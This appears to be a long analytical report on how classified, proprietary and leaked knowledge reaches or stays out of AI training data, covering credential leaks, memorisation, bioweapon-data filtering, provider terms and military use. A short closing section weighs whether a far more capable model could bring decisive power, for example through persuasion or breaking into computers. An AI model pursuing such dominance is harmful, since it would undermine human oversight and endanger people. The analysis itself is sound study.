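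WikiLeaks counted 261 million words in the leaked US diplomatic cables, which is about 350 million tokens. That is about 1/9,000 of Galison's estimate for the pages classified from 1978 to 2003. More than half of the cables were unclassified, and only 6 percent were secret.

Some leaks never reach the ordinary web. In the summer of 2026, records from the military training centre of Bauman University in Moscow circulated on a darknet forum, according to DomainTools' *University Leak Exposes Russia’s Military Cyber Training Pipeline*. Common Crawl doesn't crawl such forums, so their contents enter a corpus only if somebody copies or describes them on an ordinary web page.

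### Flashcards, game forums and code

American soldiers who guard nuclear weapons in Europe used public flashcard websites to memorise their security procedures. *US troops accidentally leak nuclear secrets via study apps* (Berry, 2021) reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found the cards by searching for terms associated with nuclear bases. The cards dated from 2013 to April 2021 and disappeared after Bellingcat asked NATO and the US military for comment. Many had been visible for years, according to NTI's *When We Leaked Nuclear Secrets on a Free App*, so a monthly web crawl could have saved them dozens of times.

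Players of *War Thunder*, a military simulation game, post tank and aircraft manuals on its forum, usually to win arguments about the game's accuracy. Sandboxx's *How serious are ‘War Thunder’s’ classified document leaks?* counts between 11 and 30 such posts from July 2021 to September 2023, depending on the definition of a leak. Most of the documents were old, many were restricted rather than classified, and most were already online elsewhere. For example, a 730-page manual for a prototype fighter had been available for years.

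UK Defence Journal calls a later post of pages from a Harrier flight manual "at least the ninth known case", so it presumably uses a narrower definition. The manual was unclassified but marked C, which limits it to government agencies and their contractors. The forum's moderators removed the post and temporarily banned the user. They usually act fast, and removed one French tank manual within hours, so a monthly crawl would probably miss the forum copy and find one posted elsewhere.

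Programmers make similar mistakes with code. In 2022 Toyota disclosed that a subcontractor had left part of the source code for one of its customer services on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, for almost five years. The code included a key to a server with data on 296,019 customers. Toyota changed the key and said it couldn't rule out that someone had used it.

### Court exhibits, official releases and former staff

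Trials of people accused of revealing secrets can make those secrets public. At the 1951 espionage trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, prosecutors entered as an exhibit a sketch containing a secret of the implosion bomb. The judge sealed the sketch, but it became public in 1966. Physicists who examined it then thought it too crude to have helped anyone much. The Los Angeles Review of Books mentions the case in its review of a history of nuclear secrecy.

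Commercial secrets get out this way too. In 2023 someone used a marker pen to cross out the budgets of several video games in documents that Sony gave to an American court, but the numbers were still legible in the scans. The court took the files down, but reporters had already published the figures.

Freedom-of-information laws require governments to release documents on request, usually after an official has blacked out the sensitive parts. In 2011 Britain's Ministry of Defence apologised for a report on nuclear submarines released under such a law, because anyone could read the blacked-out passages by copying them into another document. Software that extracts text from PDFs for a training corpus would probably capture such passages too, without anyone at the developer noticing.

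Former employees write books and give talks. Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, submitted his memoir to the US Energy Department for review, and the department asked for extensive changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) notes that officials did not try to force the changes on him or stop the book. After the New York Times reported the dispute, the book became Amazon's best-selling physics title. Online profiles each reveal less, but there are many more of them. In 2015 a group called Transparency Toolkit published a searchable collection of more than 27,000 résumés of people in intelligence work, some of which named secret programmes.

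### Working passwords in Common Crawl

Secrets in a web crawl are hard to count because most of them look like ordinary text. Passwords and API keys (strings that let one program use another company's service) are easier to count, because many have a recognisable format and software can test whether they work.

*Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 Common Crawl archive by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials. The archive holds 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion web pages. The software searched for strings that looked like credentials and counted only those that could be used to log in successfully. It found 11,908, on 2.76 million pages, or about one page in a thousand.

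Sixty-three percent of the keys were on more than one page, and one appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Typically, a developer had written a key into the code of a web page instead of keeping it on a server. Nearly 1,500 of the keys were for Mailchimp, a service for sending mass emails. Truffle Security couldn't contact the roughly 12,000 site owners, so it worked with the service providers to cancel or replace several thousand keys.

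The title overstates the finding, because the company scanned raw web pages, not the corpus of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and many of the keys were in page code that developers discard when they extract text. Credentials are more likely to reach a model through public code collections, which developers use almost whole. In November 2025 the security engineer Luke Marshall reported scanning all 5.6 million public projects on GitLab, another code-sharing site, with the same software. He found 17,430 working credentials, about one for every 320 projects.

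These audits show that people publish closed material by accident and may not notice for years, but they are weak evidence about company documents. A programmer puts a key on a page to make the page work, whereas no website needs a process recipe. Memos also have no standard format, and no automatic test can show that one is genuine. Researchers could search a crawl for the warnings that companies and armies print on restricted documents, then check a sample by hand. They would miss every unmarked file, probably including most of a firm's working notes.

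### Working out a secret from public facts

In 1978 the American magazine *The Progressive* commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. Over six months he read published accounts, toured weapons plants with the Energy Department's permission and interviewed employees, usually telling them what he was working on. He pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from their answers and his reading. Some of the employees may have told him classified information.

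The magazine sent the department a draft and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that parts of the article were classified under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers weapons data no matter who produces it, and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the editors refused, the government sued to stop publication.

The government argued that even public facts can become dangerous when someone brings them together. The defendants replied that any diligent reader could find what Morland had found. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin sided with the government. He found that public sources suggested several possible designs, but that none correctly described the type in American weapons. He also gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognise which facts were relevant, ask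 the right questions and guess correctly.

Warren didn't think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. After the parties failed to agree on mediation, he barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages while the case continued.

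The ban lasted about six months. In April physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. A researcher also found two weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library because the government had declassified them by mistake. In June Warren refused to lift the ban, reasoning that the error didn't put the reports in the public domain. In September a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher who had worked out his own design. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979. No appeals court ruled on whether the government can classify what a private citizen works out.

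The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data (2015), suggests that the government dropped the lawsuit to avoid losing. He adds that Morland's version became the standard description of the bomb, apparently validated by the government's interest in the case. Before the lawsuit, readers had no sure way of choosing between the published accounts, but by suing over one, the government indicated that it was close to the truth.

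A language model is trained on far more text than Morland read, so it should be better at collecting scattered facts. But, as with the reader of 1978, it could produce several plausible answers, and there would be no way to identify the right one without an experiment or an official reaction.

### Whether models retain leaked text

A model may be trained on a leaked document and retain almost nothing of it, because memorisation depends heavily on repetition. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, language models generated it about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. Developers remove most duplicates before training, which makes word-for-word recall even rarer.

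A model can sometimes reproduce text that appeared in only one training document, though. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce such text. Repetition within the document still helped, since one string of 87 characters appeared ten times.

Language models also recall facts more accurately when more training documents mention them. In 2023 Kandpal and others tested BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, on trivia questions. It answered about 25 percent correctly when about ten training documents were relevant to the question and more than 55 percent when 10,000 were. A model can therefore probably answer questions about the diplomatic cables that journalists quoted often, but few about the rest. It would do even worse on a manual that was posted on one forum for an afternoon, unless other pages repeated the contents.

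### Hazardous text that developers remove

Developers also create gaps on purpose by removing public text they consider dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons.

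The filter had two steps. Software first flagged any document containing at least two words from a list that another model had compiled from 24,453 biology papers. A small classifier could then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The strongest version of the filter skipped the second step and removed everything flagged, 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage. In a later stage with more scientific text, the word list flagged 9.36 percent of documents, but the classifier would have removed only 4.96 percent. It would therefore have cleared nearly half of the documents that the strongest version removed there.

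The team tested the models on multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. The test's designers had chosen knowledge that was harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. It also had the models judge each answer without seeing the others. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no loss in subjects other than biology.

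The filtered models also learned little when the team trained them further on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers it had removed. Other safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, while filtering held up for 10,000. This suggests that a small model would learn little from one leaked manual. But the filtered models could still use the information well when the team gave them a passage containing the answer.

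Commercial developers publish less about filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues complain that those who mention it don't say precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous material from the data for gpt-oss, the open models it released in August 2025. Anthropic reported the same month that filtering had cut an experimental model's margin over guessing by a third on a test of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, without a clear loss elsewhere.

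Neither result shows how filtering would work in a much larger model. A filter removes documents about a subject but leaves the related chemistry and biology, and a larger model might be better at working out the missing information from what remains, much as Morland did.

### Which secrets leak

Leaked documents are a tiny share of closed material, and even a very large leak may add little public text. Journalists who received the Panama Papers, 11.5 million documents from a law firm, published a database of companies and their owners but kept most of the documents private.

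Leaked material isn't a random sample of what is secret. Leakers like Manning choose documents that they think the public should see, which tend to be about policy and war. Careless leaks depend more on how many people have access to a document. If each of n people with access independently leaks it in a given year with probability q, the chance that it leaks that year is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were one in a million, a figure invented for illustration, a manual issued to 10,000 soldiers would have about a 1 percent chance of leaking, and a recipe that 50 engineers can open would have about a 0.005 percent chance.

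Valuable manufacturing secrets also tend to go to buyers. The stolen chip recipes went to competitors and suppliers, who had no reason to publish them. Public leaks therefore probably contain far more about how to operate equipment than about how to make it. Exceptions could still matter, because a single page giving the right temperature or pressure could be worth more to a manufacturer than all 251,000 cables.

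## What do AI systems learn when firms and governments let them in?

Leaks bring only small parts of closed material into public text, but owners can also give a model access to their files. What the model learns depends on the kind of access. With inference access, a trained model processes documents without any change to its parameters. A maintenance engineer might give it a pump's service history and get a diagnosis, but the model retains nothing about the pump after the session ends. With training access, training on the documents changes the model's parameters, and the model retains some of their contents.

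A middle option is for software to save notes from one session and supply them in the next. The organisation then builds up knowledge without changing the model, and it can correct or delete the notes, which is much easier than removing a particular fact from a trained model.

Small firms may not need to train a model on their documents, because leading models can read about a million tokens at once. A company with 100,000 tokens of distinct text, the low assumption in the earlier estimate of company documents, could show a model everything it has written. A large manufacturer has far too much text for that, so search software has to pick out passages, and the model's answer depends on whether it picks the right ones.

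### What the main providers promise

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content", which covers both what business customers submit and the answers they get. Its *Service Specific Terms* contain two exceptions. A customer can turn on a setting that permits training, and can have a model fine-tuned (trained further) on its data for its own use. OpenAI doesn't train on business data by default and promises not to share one customer's custom model with anyone else.

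| Type of use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Business account | No training | No training by default |
| Business customer that opts in | May train | May train |
| Custom model | For that customer only | For that customer only |
| Personal account | May train if the user's setting allows it | May train unless the user opts out |

Microsoft promises in *Privacy and protections* not to train its underlying models on conversations with its workplace chatbot. It makes the same promise about the contents of files that people open with Copilot, its AI assistant, in programs such as Word. In April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* ruled out using paid customers' prompts and files to improve Google's products.

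A provider that promises not to train on customers' data may still keep it. Anthropic may keep data from customers' use of models it designates as "Covered Models" and review it for safety, even if it had agreed with a customer not to store anything. It can also change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Outsiders can't inspect a training run to check that a provider has kept its promise, but most providers probably do, because one caught breaking it would face lawsuits and lose customers.

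Consumers get weaker terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on a person's ChatGPT conversations unless the person opts out or uses a temporary chat. In 2025, Anthropic changed its policy and required existing users to choose a training setting by October 8. According to its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic keeps new chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presents training as a choice, whereas S&P Global's *Are we the data?* (2026) concludes that both companies train on consumer chats by default.

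The difference matters for closed knowledge because employees also have personal accounts. If an engineer pastes a fault report into her own ChatGPT account, the report may become training data. OpenAI tries to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, but a filter that looks for names and addresses would not be designed to remove a furnace temperature. Nobody has published an estimate of how much company material reaches developers this way. Many firms use contracts to limit what suppliers collect and train on, but these don't cover an employee's private account. S&P Global found that 40 percent of multinationals use such contracts, compared with 27 percent of local and national firms.

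### What closed documents add

Nvidia ran an early test of training access in 2023, when it trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on about 24 billion more tokens, mostly its own design documents, code and bug reports. It called the resulting models ChipNeMo. Chip designers then rated the models' answers to their questions. A ChipNeMo model with 13 billion parameters did about as well as a general model with 70 billion when both could search the company's documents. The general model made better use of passages that contained the answer, while the ChipNeMo model did better when the search returned the wrong passage.

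These models are long out of date, so the size of the advantage is weak evidence about current ones. But the result suggests that training on closed documents will continue to help most when search fails.

Later tests have mostly given models documents to read. FAB-Bench and the filtering experiment by O'Brien and colleagues both suggest that models can use unfamiliar text fairly well if it contains the answer.

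Company files often don't explain how the firm works. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, argue that much of what determines how a firm operates is in chat threads, voice notes and the margins of proposals. For example, a firm's definition of a "qualified" sales lead may differ from the usual one without any document explaining it. They have no controlled test of the argument, and Avini works for a company that sells a corporate language model.

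Closed data can also be wrong. Quartz describes a large computer manufacturer that had collected data from its machines for seven years before anyone looked at it. A contractor then found that two of the 70 fields had been wrong the whole time, though the story comes from the contractor, which sells data clean-up. A model trained on the records would have learned the errors.

### When the rules aren't in the files

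Software is a good place to test what happens when an AI system has all the documents but the rules aren't written in them. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, which are models that can search, edit and run a project's code, on tasks from 25 real projects in specialised fields. An agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1 percent of the tasks, and only about 23 percent when it was given the source code of everything the correct solution depended on.

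In one case, an agent was asked to write a function that sets up a search system. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. The project adds a standard template to each user's query before converting it into numbers, so the function had to add the same template to the stored documents, or the two wouldn't match. No comment or manual mentioned this. The function also had to register its language model in a shared list, because other parts of the program get their model from that list and would otherwise silently use a different one. The agent never looked for either rule because nothing suggested that it was missing something.

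The team's remedy, PRAXIS, has the agent practice on existing code. It deletes the body of a function, asks the agent to rewrite it, and runs both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the agent gets up to three rounds to correct its version, then writes a note on the rule it missed. The system attaches each note to the code it concerns and shows it to any agent that later opens that code.

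| What the agent had besides the project's code | Tasks solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 19.1 |
| Notes made by reading the code | 27.5 |
| Notes made by practising on the code | 32.1 |

The results of Jiang and colleagues suggest that these rules are not, as they claim, tacit knowledge that exists only in developers' minds. The agent kept nearly two thirds of its improvement when it made its notes only by reading, and it gained the rest by experimenting on the code, without asking any developers. In Collins's terms, the rules were relational knowledge, which people could have stated but hadn't. We can't tell from the experiment how much more the developers could have told the agent. Even with all its notes, it failed two thirds of the tasks.

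The benefit also varied a lot between models. The notes raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 16.0 to 42.8 percent, but that of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26.0 to 27.5 percent.

A coding agent can practise because a computer runs each attempt in seconds and the existing function provides the right answer. A factory could offer similar practice with a simulator, or with old batches whose settings and results it recorded. For a process without good records, each attempt would use material and machine time.

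### Learning from recorded decisions

Another way to capture unstated knowledge is to show a model what experts did and have it infer the rules. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tried this with mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They gave GPT-4o 320 transcripts in which a primary-school pupil makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an experienced teacher would have given. GPT-4o then listed the steps that experts seemed to follow. The team compared this list with a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors.

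The team then gave people with no experience of tutoring mathematics one of the two sets of steps, or none, and asked them to reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. Without guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. With the interviewed experts' method they scored 0.43 points below, and with the steps GPT-4o had inferred they scored about the same as the experts.

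The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Most of the inferred steps' advantage over the interview method was in the caring score, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The inferred steps include acknowledging the pupil's effort and ending on an encouraging note, which the interview method only lists among many options. GPT-4o also graded the replies by its own standards. In a separate part of the study, it scored replies it had written without any guidance about as highly as the experts' replies. Eight experienced tutors rated only a sample as a check on the scores.

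Still, the study shows that records of decisions can contain things that the experts left out of interviews. The method needs records of both the situation and the response, which a tutoring website keeps automatically. Call centres, insurers and hospitals have similar records, but a welder's decisions leave none unless someone films them.

### The trade in expert and company knowledge

Because business customers' files are off limits, developers who want closed knowledge for their general models have to buy it, for example from the people who hold it. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build the kind of financial models junior bankers produce. At a TechCrunch conference that month, Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, which recruits such experts for AI developers, argued that employees own the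 knowledge in their heads. He said Mercor tells its contractors not to upload former employers' documents.

OpenAI later went further, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which relays a Wired report. OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors for actual files from past or current jobs, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code, along with the request that prompted each one. The contractors were to remove confidential material themselves with a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing".

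Those files usually belong to an employer or a client. Lawyers quoted by Storyboard18 see a serious intellectual-property risk in relying on contractors to recognise what is confidential. Removing everything proprietary from a pricing spreadsheet may leave little except its layout, while removing only the names may still reveal the method, which the firm would want to protect. As in the Samsung case, the law is much harder on someone who takes a document than on someone who uses experience.

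Failed companies sell their whole archives. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, sells their chat messages, emails and source code to AI developers, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 per company, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. SimpleClosure had received more than $1 million for almost 100 data sets, so the average price was close to the bottom of that range unless the total was well above $1 million. Archives from healthcare and finance companies cost more.

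SimpleClosure says it removes personal data first. A company generally owns its employees' work messages, so it can sell them even if the employees object. But an archive may also contain drawings or price lists that a customer or supplier shared in confidence, which the failed company has no right to sell.

Developers want the archives partly to build simulated workplaces in which agents practise office tasks. Gizmodo gives the example of planning a colleague's birthday celebration, and cites a report that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending up to $1 billion on such simulations. Agents may learn from this practice how work passes from person to person in an office. The archives probably contain less about manufacturing, because most of the sellers are failed start-ups. A turbine maker with 40 years of test records is more likely to be bought by a competitor, which would want to keep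 the records.

Employers can also record work as it happens. Reuters reported in April 2026 that Meta was installing software on its American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots as training data for AI agents. The dispute is about consent more than ownership, since Meta owns the computers and the work. The recordings show how people operate software step by step, a level of detail that manuals leave out. They don't show why someone chose one option over another, unless the person typed the reason.

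Some companies also want to pool personal data. The head of Vana, which is building a system for this, told Quartz that if 100 million people contributed their data from five platforms, the total would be 450 trillion tokens. That is nearly as much as Epoch's median estimate for the indexed web. It works out to 4.5 million tokens per person, or about 1,400 hours of typing, so much of the total must be machine-made records, such as lists of songs someone has played.

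### Models on military networks

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic to develop prototypes for military use (Biddle 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. That December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where military staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. The site offered only Google's Gemini at first, and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in the summer of 2026.

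Early in 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic wanted contract terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", and when the talks failed it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. The documents Biddle obtained also contain a clause under which OpenAI would provide a model with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause came from a draft and isn't in the final contract.

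On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their AI on classified systems (Associated Press, *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*). By September about 90 percent of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. Michael also said that depending on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

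In all these cases, models have access to the material only during inference. Models on classified networks answer questions about secret documents, including in the analysis of targets in Iran, but don't learn from them. That may be one reason the Pentagon could change suppliers within months. The documents stayed where they were, so the new models could read them as the old ones had. If Anthropic's models had trained on the same material for years, the new models would have had to learn whatever Anthropic's had retained.

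In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in data centres accredited for secret work, on a copy of the model. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon would first test the approach on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

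By autumn 2026 there was no public sign that training on classified data had begun, though the Pentagon might not announce it. Companies were still preparing places where it could happen. In July the cloud provider CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced that they would run CoreWeave's AI systems inside facilities approved for the most sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

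These safeguards don't address the rule that officials, even those with clearance, are supposed to see only the secrets their work requires. With inference access, software can check a user's permissions before it gives the model a file. But once a model has learned from many files, its answers could draw on any of them, and its parameters carry no permissions for software to check. The Pentagon could train a separate copy for each group of users, but each would then learn from less data.

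Everyday use is well behind the announcements. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil had no programming interface, didn't let the official build agents, and couldn't work inside an email inbox. The official claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. That is one person's estimate, and access seems to vary, since a photograph from July shows the GenAI.mil task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents. But if the complaint is typical, much of the staff could only paste text into a chat window, which limits how much closed material the models even read.

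### The Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, including the ones that design nuclear weapons. The laboratories hold decades of measurements and simulation results, many of which never appeared in a journal. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that directs the department to build a shared computing platform and train scientific models on federal data sets. The platform can also include companies' proprietary data, subject to rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property.

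The following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. The agreements stated an intent to work together but gave the companies no right to train their general models on the laboratories' data. The order left the department to write the rules on who would own and license the results, and those rules will largely determine whether the laboratories' unpublished work stays in government models or also reaches commercial ones.

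Laboratory data could teach a model more than an office archive could. It includes failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish, and a model trained on both successes and failures could learn where a method stops working. But someone would first have to explain what the numbers measure, as with a factory's sensor logs.

### Who gains

When a firm or agency trains a separate copy of a model on its own files, the general model learns nothing from them. If a turbine maker did this with its test records, its engineers would have a better assistant, but a rival using the public version would be no better off. The provider would earn a fee without getting the records.

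Providers do gain something indirectly, because customers can send them feedback on bad answers and sales staff hear which tasks the models can't do. A developer that learns its model is poor at reading pump curves can hire retired pump engineers to write exercises. The model can then learn a general skill that many customers will pay for, but not the settings that any one customer uses.

Firms with extensive records gain the most from a private copy of a model, since a workshop that never wrote anything down has nothing to train the copy on. What general models learn depends more on who is willing to sell their knowledge or carelessly pastes it into a prompt. Owners of failed companies and retired professionals have good reasons to sell, but a chipmaker whose recipe took five years and more than a billion dollars to develop has almost no reason to. Under current business terms, it can use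 a leading model without giving the recipe to anyone else.

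## Does the missing knowledge matter most for material power?

As long as chipmakers and weapons laboratories control their files this tightly, the models that everyone else uses will lack much of what they know. Some people conclude that a developer with a far more capable model than its rivals still couldn't dominate them, because the model would know too little about how to make things. In steps, the argument is:

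1. Training corpora lack much of the knowledge that people use in their work.
2. Owners hide their most valuable knowledge, so the gap is widest where material power lies.
3. A capable AI could not recover the missing knowledge quickly.
4. Intelligence trained on text would therefore not, by itself, bring a decisive strategic advantage.

Chip recipes, furnace schedules and the unrecorded adjustments to the F-1 engine are good evidence that much working knowledge is missing from training data. But the conclusion assumes that nobody can dominate without making things, and someone might gain power by persuading people or breaking into their computers. Because the conclusion includes the words "by itself", the argument also wouldn't apply to a government that already owns arsenals and opens its files to a model.

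### Do owners hide their most powerful knowledge?

Owners keep things secret for many reasons. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The Air Force refused to hand over the accident report, claiming it would reveal military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted the claim in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). When a victim's daughter obtained the report in 2000, it described a poorly maintained aircraft and almost nothing about the equipment. Officials also classify some things out of habit, such as replies to emails, and some secrets soon lose their value, such as a launch date.

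A lot of very powerful knowledge is public. Reactor physics is in textbooks. The US government protects its secret files with AES, an encryption method that anyone can read and implement. Linux, whose source code is public, runs most of the world's servers. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

The price of a secret is also a poor measure of how much it contributes to material power. Textbook physics contributes more to a working memory chip than any recipe does, but nobody pays for it because every competitor already has it. Firms hide the knowledge their competitors lack, and a model that has read the textbooks lacks much of the same knowledge. A factory with one critical setting wrong may produce no working chips at all, so the argument that the missing knowledge matters most is still partly right.

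However, a newcomer needs only one solution to each problem, and an industry usually has several. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron each developed their own 10-nanometre-class memory, so a newcomer would have to find out less than the total amount of secret text suggests. The claim that owners hide the most powerful knowledge is therefore fairly accurate for manufacturing settings and mostly wrong for science and software.

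### Working it out from public knowledge

Someone who lacks a piece of knowledge can deduce it, experiment, take a product apart, hire or buy from people who have it, or steal it. Deduction requires the fewest resources because it needs only computing time, usually hours or days.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes cases in which the model independently rediscovered recent results in mathematics, physics and biology, though it could also make mistakes with great confidence and needed an expert's guidance. Rediscoveries are hard to interpret because the model may have read something close to the answer. A clearer case is in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, where Smith, Wong and colleagues asked the model for ways to make a protein more cheaply. Before they showed it a rival team's paper, GPT-5 had suggested several of the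 ingredients that made the rival's method cheap. It left one off its list of priorities but tried it later, and it still needed experiments to find the right amounts.

Deduction can also adapt published instructions to a particular laboratory. Sun (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, profiles Haozhe Wang, a materials scientist at Duke University. Wang says that published methods often fail elsewhere because they depend on one laboratory's modified equipment and habits. His students expected to need months of trials to grow a thin semiconductor. His team gave an AI the published methods and the details of their equipment, and the AI's settings worked on the first run. This is one success, reported by the person who achieved it, and people still played a large part.

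OpenAI has also tested models on unpublished laboratory data, asking how changes to a protocol would affect the result. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, its specialised biology model scored 63.2 percent and its general model, GPT-5.5, scored 55.8 percent. The models can therefore predict some unpublished outcomes, but they are wrong often enough that a laboratory would still have to check their predictions.

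Deduction works best on objective secrets, such as facts of nature, and can't recover arbitrary choices, such as which supplier a firm uses.

### Finding out by experiment

AI systems have recently done well at choosing experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project on molecular cloning, in which biologists join a piece of DNA to a carrier and have bacteria copy it. GPT-5 started from a standard commercial method and proposed 8 to 10 variations in each of five rounds. Scientists tested them, taking a day or two per round, and gave the model the best results. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

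Most of the gain came from a simple change that GPT-5 suggested, concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA. Biologists usually avoid this because the cells are fragile, but it alone gave a 36-fold improvement, compared with 2.6-fold from a new combination of proteins. A model that only repeated the usual advice would have ruled out concentrating the cells.

The gains from many of the promising variations shrank when the team retested them, as expected after only one measurement of each, but the 79-fold figure held up in three repeat experiments. A robot using an early version of the method got nearly the same improvement as people did but grew only about a tenth as many colonies, presumably because it lacked some of their skill at handling cells.

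Smith and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks to look for cheaper ways to make a protein in a mixture of cell extracts and chemicals. Over six months the system tested 36,000 mixtures and reached a cost of $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the rival team's method.

People did more of this work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the machine instructions. Results for identical mixtures could vary by more than 40 percent until the staff reformulated some of the ingredients. Costs fell sharply in the fourth round, when GPT-5 got internet access and the rival's paper. The staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract around that time, so nobody can tell how much each change helped.

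Yield also depended on the container. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells the robots used for testing, probably because tubes let in more oxygen. The $698 comparison uses the rival's published figures, not a new run of its mixture at Ginkgo, and results this sensitive to the container could easily differ between laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one production system.

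Two later projects used the robotic laboratory of Molecule.one, a chemistry company, and gave the model some choice of problem. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to a reaction that joins carbon and nitrogen atoms. Chemists picked this idea and three others from a shortlist of the system's proposals. The average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and chemists who repeated 14 of the reactions by hand got better yields in 11. Another of the four ideas was wrong.

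In October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon worked with the same laboratory on a new way to join two common molecular building blocks. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the first 384 experiments largely failed because two ingredients were incompatible, which neither the chemists nor the AI had foreseen. Chemists found the cause by testing the products. One experiment had worked without the problem ingredient, and after the team replaced that ingredient, 37 of the next 96 experiments succeeded. The team went from analysing the failed series to a final result in less than two weeks, according to the dates in ITHome's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*.

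| Task | Experiments | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA cloning | 44 reactions and 13 ways of inserting the DNA | Cycles of 1 to 2 days | 79 times as many correct clones |
| Protein production | 36,000 mixtures | 6 months | $422 a gram, against $698 |
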